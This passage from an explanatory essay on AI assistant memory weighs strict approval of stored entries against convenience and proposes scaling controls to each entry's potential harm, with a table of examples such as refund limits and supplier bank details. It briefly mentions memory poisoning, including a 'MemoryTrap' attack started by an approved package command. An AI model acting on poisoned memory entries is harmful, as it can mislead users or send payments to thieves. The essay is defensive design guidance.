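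Strict control also makes memory less convenient. People use memory so that they don't have to repeat themselves, and an assistant that asked for approval before remembering every preference would defeat that purpose. Biotrackr starts each conversation without any history unless the user chooses to continue an old one. This limits the influence of a poisoned conversation, but it also means that the assistant remembers nothing by default. By contrast, one project in the study by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues has an AGENTS.md file that tells agents to update the file whenever they learn something that future tasks might need. Waiting for a person to approve each addition would slow this down, and the project might lose useful lessons.

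Frequent approval requests may not protect users much anyway, because people tend to click through them. The MemoryTrap user approved the command that started the attack, but the request was about packages, not memory. An approval request is useful only if it shows what will change, such as "Raise the refund limit from $100 to $500 for all shop orders?"

### Matching control to consequences

The best reply to both objections is to vary the control according to the harm an entry can cause. PromptRiskDB reproduces an ATLAS passage that makes this recommendation for human approval of agents' actions. It acknowledges that approvals are costly and suggests minimal oversight for minor, repetitive tasks, with approval from several people for actions that have significant consequences. Applied to stored entries, the idea might look like this:

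| Entry | Harm if it is wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A customer prefers short replies | A reply of the wrong length | Save it automatically and let the customer delete it |
| The project uses the logging module | Code that someone has to correct | Cite the code and check it before use |
| Refunds up to $100 need no approval | Repeated unapproved payments | Keep a full record and enforce the limit in the payment system |
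| A supplier's bank account number | A large payment to a thief | Keep a full record, require two approvers and telephone the supplier |

Most memories probably belong near the top of such a table, so the assistant could keep most of its convenience. Keeping the lower entries accurate also seems manageable. Vasilopoulos spent one to two hours a week maintaining 34 documents, or about two to four minutes per document.

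Still, it is hard to judge an entry's consequences when the assistant saves it. "The user trusts this website" looks like a harmless preference until the user asks for medical or financial advice. Several harmless entries can also combine into a harmful instruction. It is safer to decide when the assistant is about to act, because the software can then check how much money is involved and, if it has kept track, which entries the assistant is relying on.

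The consequences of an incorrect entry also change when the assistant gains new abilities. When the shop's assistant could only answer questions, an incorrect refund limit led to a wrong answer that an employee could correct. After the shop connected it to the payment system, the same entry could cause the assistant to send a customer $300. The shop therefore needs to reassess existing entries each time it gives the assistant a new tool, even if nobody has changed them.
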